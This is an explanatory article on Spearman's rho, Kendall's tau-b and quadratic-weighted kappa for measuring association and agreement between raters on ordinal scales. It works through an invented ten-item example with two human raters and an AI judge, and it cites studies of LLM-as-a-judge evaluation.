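# Spearman's rho and quadratic-weighted kappa for comparing raters on ordinal scales

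## Two raters, one ordered scale: association and agreement

Spearman's rho and quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK) are statistics for comparing two raters who have scored the same items on an ordered scale, such as marks from 1 to 5. Spearman's rho measures how closely the raters put the items in the same order. QWK measures how far apart their scores are, relative to the distance expected by chance. Researchers in psychology, medicine and education have long used such statistics to compare human raters, and AI researchers now use them to check whether a language model grades text the way people do. The two statistics can differ for the same set of scores because raters can put the items in the same order but give them different scores.

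### Ordinal ratings and who gives them

An ordinal scale has categories in a fixed order, but the steps between them need not be equal. A marker who gives one essay a 4 and another a 3 judges the first to be better, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, treat the numbers on such a scale as labels. In their main example, obstetric experts class recordings of a baby's heart rate during birth as normal, suspicious or pathological. Numbering these categories 1, 2 and 3 does not show how far apart they are. Analysts who need a distance usually assume that neighbouring categories are equally far apart. The usual form of quadratic-weighted kappa relies on this assumption, but Spearman's rho does not, because it uses only ranks.

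A rater is the person or system that assigns the scores. Increasingly, it is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and researchers call a model in this role an "LLM judge". *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) notes that the phrase typically means a model that evaluates the outputs of other models, but extends it to any labelling of texts or images that people traditionally did. LLM judges are attractive because they are fast and cheap. In healthcare alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used one.

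In a small legal study, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write legal assessments of European Court of Human Rights cases under three sets of instructions. Three senior law students rated how comprehensive each step of the reasoning was, from 1 to 5, with a 0 for a missing step. Three other AI models rated such assessments under the same protocol. For the statistics, the students and these three models count as six raters.

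### Ten items and three raters

The following scores are invented. Two people and an AI model each score the same ten short answers from 1 to 5:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| AI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

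The AI always scores one point higher than Rater 1, so Rater 1 is the stricter marker. A systematic gap like this between two raters' average scores is called a severity difference.

To compare two raters, analysts usually rearrange their scores into a cross-table. Each row stands for a score from one rater, each column for a score from the other, and each cell holds the number of items with that pair of scores. For the two humans it looks like this:

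| Rater 1 ↓ / Rater 2 → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | **2** | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The cells in bold form the diagonal, where both raters gave the same score. Exact agreement is the share of items on the diagonal, which here is (1 + 2 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.6. Cells further from the diagonal represent larger disagreements.

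The totals at the edge of the table are the marginal distributions, which show how often each rater used each category. Rater 1 and Rater 2 have identical marginal distributions (two 1s, three 2s, three 3s, two 4s and no 5s) but differ on four items. So two raters can be equally strict overall and use each score equally often while disagreeing about which answers deserve which score.

In a cross-table of Rater 1 and the AI, all ten items would sit one cell to the right of the diagonal, so exact agreement is zero. The AI matches Rater 2 on two of the ten items, 2 and 7.

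Real tables show the same pattern in milder form. Vanbelle and colleagues reprint one in which two experts classified 33 fetal heart recordings. The experts agreed on 23 of them, or 69.7%. For each of the other ten, the second expert chose a class one category more worrying than the first expert's. Their marginal distributions therefore differ. The first expert called 6 recordings pathological and the second called 12, a difference that could change how often a hospital intervenes in a birth.

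Exact agreement is easy to compute and explain, but it is a crude measure. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, a review written for counselling psychologists, repeat two older objections to it. It counts a small disagreement as heavily as a large one, and it overstates how well raters agree because they match on some items by chance.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most items get the same score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the median of three expert ratings for fluency was 5 for 86% of 1,600 machine-written summaries. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would therefore reach 86% exact agreement without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones. Two AI judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, matched the experts on only 13% and 25% of the summaries, but their unrounded scores tended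 to rise with the experts' scores. Their rank correlations with the experts were 0.25 and 0.30, where 0 means no association and 1 means the same order throughout. These values are modest, but the rank correlation for a judge that always gave a 5 would be undefined, because that judge wouldn't order the summaries at all.

### The same order or the same scores

Two properties are in play here. Association is the degree to which one rater's scores rise with the other's, whatever their levels. Agreement is the degree to which two raters give the same or nearby scores. (Concordance will do as a word for either, where the choice between them is still open.)

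In the invented data, Rater 1 and the AI have perfect association because they put the answers in the same order, with the same ties. The association between the two humans is strong but imperfect. Rater 1 puts item 4 above item 2 and item 10 above item 7, while Rater 2 reverses both pairs. For a few other pairs, one rater gives a tie and the other doesn't. But the humans agree more often on exact scores, with six matches compared with none between Rater 1 and the AI.

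Tinsley and Weiss made this distinction fifty years ago, under slightly different names. They used "interrater agreement" for the extent to which judges make exactly the same judgments, and "interrater reliability" for the degree to which ratings are proportional when expressed as deviations from each judge's own mean. They illustrated the difference with made-up scores from three judges rating the empathy of ten counsellors on a nine-point scale. In one case, a counsellor who gets a 1 from the first judge gets a 3 from the second and a 5 from the third, and the same spacing holds all the way up to 5, 7 and 9. The judges order the counsellors identically but never give a counsellor the same score, and their averages of 3, 5 and 7 imply quite different verdicts on how empathetic these counsellors are. The AI in the ten-item example is a less extreme version of the second judge.

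They advised that investigators who care only about the relative order of the counsellors can report reliability alone, but those who use the scores at face value, or rely on what the points of the scale mean, must also report agreement.

Tinsley and Weiss's second case shows the opposite pattern, with reliability of about zero but agreement that they call high. All three judges score every counsellor between 3 and 5, and for seven of the ten counsellors their scores lie within one point of each other. By Tinsley and Weiss's own strict definition, however, the judges agree on only one counsellor. The counsellors may really be alike, or the judges may have used too little of the scale, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

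### Reliability as a share of variance

That case is easier to follow with the definition of reliability that is now standard. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, define it as the ratio of the variability between the subjects to the total variability of all measurements. In symbols:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

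Here the numerator is the variance due to real differences between the items, and the error term includes all other variance. If the items hardly differ, the numerator is close to zero, and reliability is low even if the raters' errors are small. Reliability is therefore a property of a scale used on a particular population of items, as Vanbelle and colleagues stress. The same two markers can look reliable on a batch of essays of mixed quality and unreliable on a batch of uniformly good ones.

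The formula does not specify whether a difference in severity counts as error. Tinsley and Weiss computed the intraclass correlation, an estimate of the ratio above, both ways for the three judges with averages of 3, 5 and 7. The same ratings gave 1.00 when the error term excluded the level differences and 0.18 when it included them. The first figure is suitable when every judge scores every counsellor and only the averages over judges matter, because a harsh judge then lowers everyone's average equally. The second is suitable when different counsellors face different judges, because luck then determines who gets the harsh one.

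Association and reliability are related but different. Under classical test theory, the correlation between two sets of scores equals the reliability only if the two raters are effectively interchangeable, with the same underlying true scores and equally large errors. This equality fails when raters share a bias. If two markers both reward long answers, their scores will rise and fall together for a reason unrelated to quality.

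Pittelkow and colleagues observe that researchers still often use "reliability" and "agreement" interchangeably, and there are examples in the AI literature. Li and colleagues list the raw agreement rate and Cohen's kappa under "reliability" in their table of metrics. Raina and colleagues call their three AI judges reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation. By "reliable" they mean that the models were consistent among themselves, although they aligned only weakly with the law students. The students and the models still ranked the three sets of instructions in the same order by average comprehensiveness, with the models' averages 0.2 to 0.3 points lower each time. So the order of three averages can be the same even where ratings of individual answers align poorly.

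### May an AI judge stand in for a human rater?

Most studies that compare AI and human scores are meant to determine whether the AI can take over the scoring. Calderon and colleagues found no standard procedure for deciding this and no accepted threshold, so researchers can't say in general whether a score of 0.6 on some measure is good enough. Human raters also disagree with each other, so even a person can't get a perfect result. Researchers therefore usually measure the concordance among the human raters, as a human-human baseline, and check whether the concordance between the AI and the humans is at least as high.

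*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes a typical argument, citing QWK as support for letting an AI judge score its whole benchmark. Five experts and the judge scored 135 submissions for, among other things, the structure of a proposed law. QWK was 0.84 between the judge and the experts' combined label, and between 0.74 and 0.90 for pairs of experts. Because QWK penalises distance between scores, the paper is claiming that the judge agrees with the experts on the scores themselves as well as their order. The raw counts fit this claim, since the judge was more than one level away from the experts' label on only two submissions.

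Other studies found less favourable results. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replaced one human rating per item with an AI rating and tested whether agreement within the panel fell by more than a small margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the AI passed in 95 of 201 model-dataset pairings, even with the best prompt for each. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three collections of human ratings in software engineering and found that the best published AI judge fell below a comparable human baseline overall on each one. Agreement also depends on which humans provide the ratings. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) correlated one judge's scores with the ratings two panels gave the same 1,600 summaries. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the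 crowdworkers.

"Agrees as well as humans do" is also ambiguous because it can mean putting items in the same order or giving them the same scores. According to He and colleagues, researchers commonly measure "agreement" with either Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, or Spearman's rho, which measures association. *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of replies to health misinformation, reports both kinds of figure for its AI judge, with a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the average of three human raters and 73% exact agreement after the scores were sorted into bins. Li and colleagues recommend reading the two kinds separately, since a correlation shows whether the judge preserves the order of the experts' scores and an agreement measure shows whether it assigns the same labels.

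Association is enough for picking the best of several answers, because only their order matters, but applying a pass mark also requires agreement on the scores. If answers in the ten-item example pass at 4 or above, each human passes two of them and the AI passes five.

The AI in that example is also hard to judge against the human-human baseline. Its scores are Rater 1's plus one, so it orders the answers exactly as Rater 1 does and has the same association with Rater 2 as Rater 1 has. Judged by association, it agrees with the humans at least as well as they agree with each other. But the humans give the same score on six of the ten items, while the AI matches Rater 2 on two and Rater 1 on none.

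## Spearman's rho: how it is computed and what it ignores

In the ten-item example, the AI and Rater 1 have the same association with Rater 2. Spearman's rho, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, measures that association. Each rater's scores are converted to ranks, and rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. It ranges from −1, when one rater's order is the exact reverse of the other's, to 1, when the orders match.

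### From scores to ranks

Ranking a rater's scores means sorting the items from lowest to highest score and numbering the positions from 1 to n. Items with the same score each get the average of their positions, which Hurley (2025), in *Completing and studentising Spearman's correlation in the presence of ties*, calls the standard approach. Rater 1 gave two 1s, which take positions 1 and 2, so both get rank 1.5. The three 2s take positions 3, 4 and 5 and get rank 4. The 3s get rank 7 and the 4s get 9.5. Rater 2 used each score as often as Rater 1 did, so each score has the same rank for both raters.

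*Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook on insurance statistics, computes ranks from the totals in a cross-table, so the items don't need to be sorted. A category's rank is L + (n + 1)/2, where L is the number of items in all lower categories and n is the number in the category itself. For a score of 2, L is 2 and n is 3, so the rank is 2 + (3 + 1)/2 = 4.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
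|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank from Rater 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Rank from Rater 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 | 9.5 | 7 | 9.5 | 7 |
| Difference d | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| d² | 0 | 6.25 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |

Write R for the first rater's ranks and S for the second's. Rho is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})(S_i - \bar{S})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2 \, \sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2}}$$

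The numerator is large when both raters rank the same items above average. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. For the two humans, the mean rank is 5.5, the products in the numerator add up to 65, and the squared deviations add up to 77.5 for each rater, so rho is 65/77.5 = 0.839. Each of the AI's scores is one point higher than Rater 1's, which gives the same ranks, so its rho is exactly 1 with Rater 1 and 0.839 with Rater 2.

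Sharing the average rank keeps rho from depending on the order in which tied items are listed. If an analyst instead gives the lower rank to the tied item nearer the top of the list, rho for the two humans becomes 0.903. If the analyst numbers ties from the bottom, it becomes 0.721, even though neither rater has changed a score. *Transformation of Mean Opinion Scores* (2020), a study of speech-quality ratings, found that overlooked ties distort rho most when there are fewer than about 15 conditions to rank.

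### The shortcut, and why ties break it

Many textbooks give a simpler formula that needs only the rank differences:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

*RedactionBench* (2026) gives both formulas and restricts the shortcut to data without ties, because its denominator assumes a fixed sum of squared deviations. Without ties, each rater's ranks are the numbers 1 to n in some order, so their squared deviations always add up to n(n² − 1)/12, which is 82.5 for ten items.

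Ties make the total smaller because they bring ranks closer together. A group of t tied items lowers it by (t³ − t)/12, which is 0.5 for a pair and 2 for a group of three. Each human's ratings contain two tied pairs and two tied groups of three, so the total drops by 5, from 82.5 to 77.5. Since the two humans have the same total, the correct value is 1 − 25/(2 × 77.5) = 0.839. The shortcut gives 1 − 25/(2 × 82.5) = 0.848.

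An error of 0.009 would hardly matter, but the error can be much larger. If a rater gives all ten answers a 3, every item gets rank 5.5, the squared differences from Rater 1's ranks add up to 77.5, and the shortcut gives 0.53. That would pass for a moderate association in many papers, even though the rater didn't distinguish between any of the answers. The general formula gives 0/0, so the correlation is undefined. The shortcut is therefore best avoided for ratings on a short scale. Statistical software that calculates the Pearson correlation of average ranks handles ties correctly.

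The name "Spearman's rank correlation" is also used for a different statistic. Warrens (2014), in *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa*, uses "rank scores" for the category numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the name to the Pearson correlation of those numbers. For the two humans that correlation is 0.810, not the 0.839 above.

### What a change of scale does to rho

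Rho depends only on the ranks of the scores, so it stays the same under any strictly increasing change to one rater's scores, meaning one that keeps higher scores higher and equal scores equal. Rater 1's scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 could become 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 10, 20, 70 and 95, and rho with Rater 2 would still be 0.839. Pearson's correlation of the raw scores also stays the same when a constant is added or the whole scale is stretched evenly, but it changes when the scale is stretched unevenly. If a rater copies Rater 1 but gives a 5 wherever Rater 1 gives a 4, Pearson's correlation between the two is 0.979, while rho is 1.

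As a result, rho cannot show differences in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, yet the Pearson correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Two of the models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the same correlation of 0.53 although their average scores were 149 points apart. Sunkavalli used Pearson's correlation but notes that Spearman's also ignores severity "by construction". More data would not help, because converting scores to ranks removes the information about their level.

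Rho also ignores whether one rater stretches the scale more than another, which can mislead researchers who care about the size of an effect. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), one person and an AI judge rated program code recovered by a decompiler, before and after a language model had tidied it up. Their ratings had a rho of 0.77, and both usually preferred the tidied version, but the improvement was 2.8 times as large by the judge's scores as by the human's. On the clarity of names, for example, their averages for the tidied code were close (4.60 from the human, 4.65 from the judge), but the human gave the raw code 2.05 and the judge gave it 1.10. With only one human rater, the study can't show which of them was wrong about the raw code.

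Ignoring the size of the steps between ratings is an advantage when nobody knows how large those steps are. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined an ordinal scale as one whose numbers can be changed in any way that preserves their order. If the labels "normal", "suspicious" and "pathological" could just as well be coded 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 10, a statistic that changes with the coding partly measures the choice of numbers, while rho stays the same. Rho can also directly compare a human's marks from 1 to 5 with a model's scores from 0 to 100.

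Stevens nevertheless objected to using rank correlations on ordinal data, because they treat successive ranks as equally far apart. Rho does treat ranks this way, but it takes the distances between categories from the data instead of from the category numbers. The distance between two neighbouring categories is half the combined number of items in them. For Rater 1, a 1 and a 2 are 2.5 ranks apart, while a 2 and a 3 are 3 ranks apart, because more answers got a 2 or a 3 than a 1 or a 2. If ten very weak answers were added, the step from 1 to 2 would grow even though Rater 1's standards hadn't changed. So rho doesn't assume that categories are evenly spaced, but its value depends on which items are in the sample.

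That is usually acceptable when only the order will be used, for instance to decide which cases a doctor should look at first. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures for language data, notes that researchers commonly use rank correlations to rank systems and to compare models with humans.

### Few categories, many ties

A rater who scores 100 items on a five-point scale ties at least 950 of the 4,950 possible pairs, and reaches that minimum only by using all five scores equally often. Most raters don't, and AI judges often use very little of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) asked AI judges to rate responses from 1 to 10. The better response in a pair often scored above 8 and the worse one only slightly lower, so ties were frequent even on a ten-point scale. Hurley points out that even recent work on rho's behaviour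 in large samples covers only data without ties, which is a reason to distrust textbook significance tests on short scales.

When a rater merges neighbouring categories, the order of the answers within them is lost. For example, a second AI might give a 3 to every answer Rater 1 scored 1 or 2, and a 4 to all the others. It would never put two answers in the opposite order to Rater 1, but its rho with Rater 1 would be 0.898 instead of 1, because it ties many pairs that Rater 1 separates.

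The second AI's rho with Rater 2 is also 0.898, higher than the 0.839 between the two humans. The humans reverse each other's order only among the five weakest answers and among the five strongest. The AI gives every answer within each group the same grade, so it has no reversals there. These ties lower its rho, but by less than the reversals lower the humans' rho. An AI that can only tell weak answers from strong ones would therefore beat a human who uses four grades when rho is compared with the human-human baseline. This is a good reason to report how many categories each rater used.

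Squeezing can't go on helping forever. If the AI gives item 1 a 3 and everything else a 4, its rho with Rater 1 falls to 0.48. If it gives every answer the same score, rho is undefined, because the ranks have no variance. (The same problem comes up when resampling a small data set, where a sample may by chance contain only items with equal scores.)

Some researchers replace undefined correlations with zero. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does this for the Matthews correlation, which is Pearson's correlation for yes-or-no data. Its models judge whether sentences contain an error, and exactly half of the sentences do, so a model that always gives the same answer has shown no ability to tell them apart, and zero is a reasonable score. Zero is harder to defend when comparing two raters without an answer key. If ten answers really are equally good, a rater who gives them all a 3 may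 be right, but a zero would make it look as if the rater had ordered them at random.

### Narrow ranges and pooled ratings

Like reliability, rho falls when the items are close in quality. In the ten-item example, rho is 0.839 for all ten answers but only 0.167 within the five weakest (items 1 to 5) and within the five strongest (items 6 to 10). Yet in each half the humans still agree exactly on three of five answers and never differ by more than one point. Most of the association in the full set comes from the gap between the halves, which both raters see. Within each half, the raters' scores mostly reflect disagreement about neighbouring scores.

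Close items may also be harder to judge, which would lower rho further. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges on two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. In the easier set, the six answers to each question came from six models of very different ability, while in the harder set they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on the harder set, where inconsistency included changing their verdict when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. The study measured consistency within a judge, not rho between raters, but a judge that contradicts itself about close answers is unlikely to rank them as another rater does. A low rho on a batch of similar items is therefore weak evidence against a rater, and rho values from batches of different spread are hard to compare.

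The same arithmetic works in reverse, so pooling ratings can inflate rho. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, pools ratings on different criteria before computing rho between AI judges and experts. The stated reasons are that samples for single criteria are small and that pooling softens the effect of ties. A larger sample does give a steadier estimate. But if the ratings stay on the same few points, pooling need not reduce the share of tied pairs, which depends on how the ratings are spread over the scale. Pooling can also introduce an association that has little to do with judging quality. If items 1 to 5 above were ratings for a hard criterion and items 6 to 10 for an easy one, pooling would raise rho from 0.167 within each criterion to 0.839 overall, mainly because both raters give higher marks on the easy criterion.

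### Kendall's tau-b

The main alternative to rho for ordered ratings is Kendall's tau-b, which compares the items two at a time. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same item higher and discordant if they put different items higher. Tau-b is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the square root of the product of two counts: the pairs that the first rater doesn't tie and the pairs that the second rater doesn't tie. Ten items make 45 pairs. The two humans have 29 concordant pairs, 2 discordant pairs and 14 that at least one of them ties, and each human separates 37 pairs, so tau-b is (29 − 2)/37 = 0.730. In *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021) note that tau-b uses only the order of the categories, whereas rho needs numerical distances between ranks, so Stevens's objection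 doesn't apply to tau-b. They also cite Kendall's finding that rho is about 1.5 times as large as tau-b over most of its range, although the two must converge as they approach 1. A tau-b of 0.5 may thus reflect as strong an association as a rho of 0.7, so values of the two shouldn't be compared directly. If a study uses only one of them, the choice seldom matters much. When de Raadt and colleagues simulated ratings on a five-point scale, the correlations between the two statistics were at least 0.99. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), which describes a competition for automatic graders, reports rho together with a version of Kendall's tau that accounts for ties. But tau-b shares rho's main limitations. It ignores severity, is undefined for a constant rater, and is higher between Rater 2 and the AI that uses only two scores (0.822) than between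 the two humans (0.730).

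## Quadratic-weighted kappa: how it is computed and what it penalises

The AI marks every answer one point higher than Rater 1. This lowers QWK, which uses the distance between the scores themselves, but does not affect rho or tau-b. QWK is a variant of Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to correct exact agreement for chance matches.

### Cohen's kappa and its weights

Cohen's kappa is

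$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed exact agreement and p_e is the exact agreement expected by chance. To find p_e, multiply the two raters' marginal proportions for each score and add up the products. For both humans these proportions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so if their scores were unrelated, they would match on 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.26 of the answers. They actually match on 0.6, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26) = 0.46. In other words, the humans get 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

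Rater 1 and the AI never match, although chance alone would produce matches on 21% of the answers, so their unweighted kappa is −0.27. That is strangely low for two raters who order the answers identically and never differ by more than one point. The value is so low because unweighted kappa counts a one-point gap the same as a four-point gap.

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, let the investigator decide how serious each disagreement is. Every cell of the cross-table gets a weight w, which is zero on the diagonal and larger for worse disagreements. If p_ij is the share of items that the first rater scored i and the second scored j, and p_i+ and p_+j are the marginal proportions, then

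$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_{i+}\, p_{+j}}$$

The numerator is the observed disagreement and the denominator is the disagreement expected by chance. Setting every off-diagonal weight to 1 gives ordinary kappa.

Cohen designed these weights for categories without an order, so they need not grow with distance. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, used an invented table of 200 cases in three categories. They gave partial credit of 0.44 for confusing categories 1 and 3 but none for confusing 1 and 2, which would make no sense on an ordered scale. Their weights raised kappa from 0.429 to 0.508, and quadratic weights would raise it to 0.567. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* warns that the choice of weights can change whether ratings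 are judged reproducible, and that quadratic weights tend to give higher values than linear ones, which grow in proportion to distance.

### Quadratic weights, step by step

QWK uses the squared distance between the two scores as the weight:

$$w_{ij} = (i - j)^2$$

Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings. A match has a penalty of 0, a one-point gap 1, a two-point gap 4 and a three-point gap 9. On a five-point scale, the largest disagreement, 1 against 5, has a penalty of 16.

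To compute QWK for the two humans, start by dividing the counts in their cross-table by ten. This puts 0.6 of the items on the diagonal and 0.4 one cell away from it. Next, build the table that would result if the raters scored independently but kept their own marginal distributions. Each cell is its row total times its column total (neither human gave a 5, so that row and column are empty):

| Rater 1 ↓ / Rater 2 → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
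|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

Then multiply every cell of both tables by its weight and add up the results. Cells at the same distance from the diagonal have the same weight, so they can share a column:

| Distance between scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sum |
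|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | |
| Observed share of items | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share expected by chance | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Observed share × weight | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Expected share × weight | 0 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 2.10 |

QWK is one minus the ratio of the observed weighted sum to the expected one, 1 − 0.40/2.10 = 0.81. Squaring makes large gaps count disproportionately. Scores three points apart make up only 8% of the expected table but about a third of its weighted sum. The human raters never disagree by more than one point, so none of their disagreements gets a large weight, and their QWK is far above their ordinary kappa of 0.46.

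Some programs divide the weights by the largest possible weight so that they run from 0 to 1, and others use weights for agreement instead of disagreement, but kappa is the same either way.

### What "chance" means

Here, "chance" means randomly reassigning one rater's scores among the answers, not raters guessing. If Rater 2's ten scores are shuffled among the ten answers, the squared difference from Rater 1's scores averages exactly 2.1 over all possible shuffles. Shuffling doesn't change how many 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s each rater gave, so each rater stays as strict as before. It removes only the link between a score and the answer it was given to.

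A QWK of 0 therefore means the raters' scores are as far apart as shuffled scores would be on average. A QWK of 1 means the scores are identical, and a negative QWK means they are further apart than shuffled scores would be on average.

The chance level depends on the raters' own scores, so it differs between pairs. It is 2.1 for the two humans but 3.1 for the AI and either human, because a lenient rater's scores are further from a strict rater's even after shuffling. The AI's leniency therefore raises both the observed disagreement and the chance level that QWK compares it with, which reduces the penalty.

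With quadratic weights, Scott's pi (1955) penalises a difference between the raters' means more than QWK does. It assumes that both raters draw their scores from one pooled distribution, and it gives Rater 1 and the AI 0.62, compared with 0.68 for QWK. *Quadratically Weighted Agreement Coefficients* (2026), a review in *Psychometrika*, proves that this version of Scott's pi never exceeds QWK and that the two are equal when the raters have the same mean.

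### The same number from means and variances

QWK can also be computed without a cross-table. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two raters' means, v₁ and v₂ their variances and cov their covariance, all computed by dividing by n, the number of items. The observed weighted sum is simply the mean squared difference (MSD) between the two scores for the same item. Expanding the square gives

$$\text{MSD} = v_1 + v_2 - 2\,\text{cov} + (m_1 - m_2)^2$$

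Independent scores have a covariance of zero, so the chance level is the same expression without the covariance term. It follows that

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSD}}{v_1 + v_2 + (m_1 - m_2)^2} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}}{v_1 + v_2 + (m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

In the ten-item example, all three raters have a variance of 1.05. The two humans have the same mean, so their chance level is 1.05 + 1.05 = 2.1. The AI's mean is one point higher, so its chance level with either human is 1.05 + 1.05 + 1² = 3.1.

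| Pair | Exact agreement | Kappa | MSD | MSD expected by chance | QWK | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 and Rater 2 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Rater 1 and AI | 0 | −0.27 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Rater 2 and AI | 0.2 | −0.01 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The AI is closer to Rater 2 by ordinary kappa, because they match on two answers, but closer to Rater 1 by QWK. The AI and Rater 2 are two points apart on items 4 and 10, which account for 8 of their total squared difference of 14.

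The second form of the formula has only the covariance in its numerator, so QWK always has the same sign as the correlation. A severity difference made ordinary kappa negative, but it can't do that to QWK. It only increases the denominator, which moves QWK towards zero. This effect grows quickly because the formula squares the difference. On a ten-point scale, an AI that scored every answer two points above Rater 1 would have a QWK of 0.34, and one that scored three points above would have 0.19.

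QWK also falls when one rater uses less of the scale than the other. The second AI from the discussion of rho, which gave only 3s and 4s, had a higher rho with the humans than they had with each other. But its QWK with each human is only 0.39, compared with 0.81 between the humans. Part of this gap comes from its leniency. If it gave 2s and 3s instead, its mean would match theirs and its QWK would rise to 0.69. The remaining gap comes mainly from its narrow range, since its variance is 0.25, compared with 1.05 for each human.

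If a rater gives every answer a 3, their scores have zero covariance with any other rater's, so QWK is 0, while rho is undefined. QWK is undefined only if both raters give every answer the same single score, because the disagreement expected by chance is then also zero.

QWK and ordinary kappa can differ as much in real data as in the invented example. *Quadratically Weighted Agreement Coefficients* reuses a 1977 table in which two neurologists used four categories to rate how likely each of 69 patients was to have multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 33 patients, and ordinary kappa is 0.30. But in 31 of the 36 disagreements they were only one category apart, and QWK is 0.63.

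### Dividing by n or by n − 1

Many statistical programs compute sample variances and covariances, which divide by n − 1. Entering them in the formula above gives the wrong answer unless the severity term changes too. Warrens quotes the corrected version, which Christof Schuster published in 2004:

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2 s_{12}}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \frac{n}{n-1}(m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

Here s₁² and s₂² are the sample variances and s₁₂ is the sample covariance. Each is n/(n − 1) times the version that divides by n, so the squared difference in means needs the same factor.

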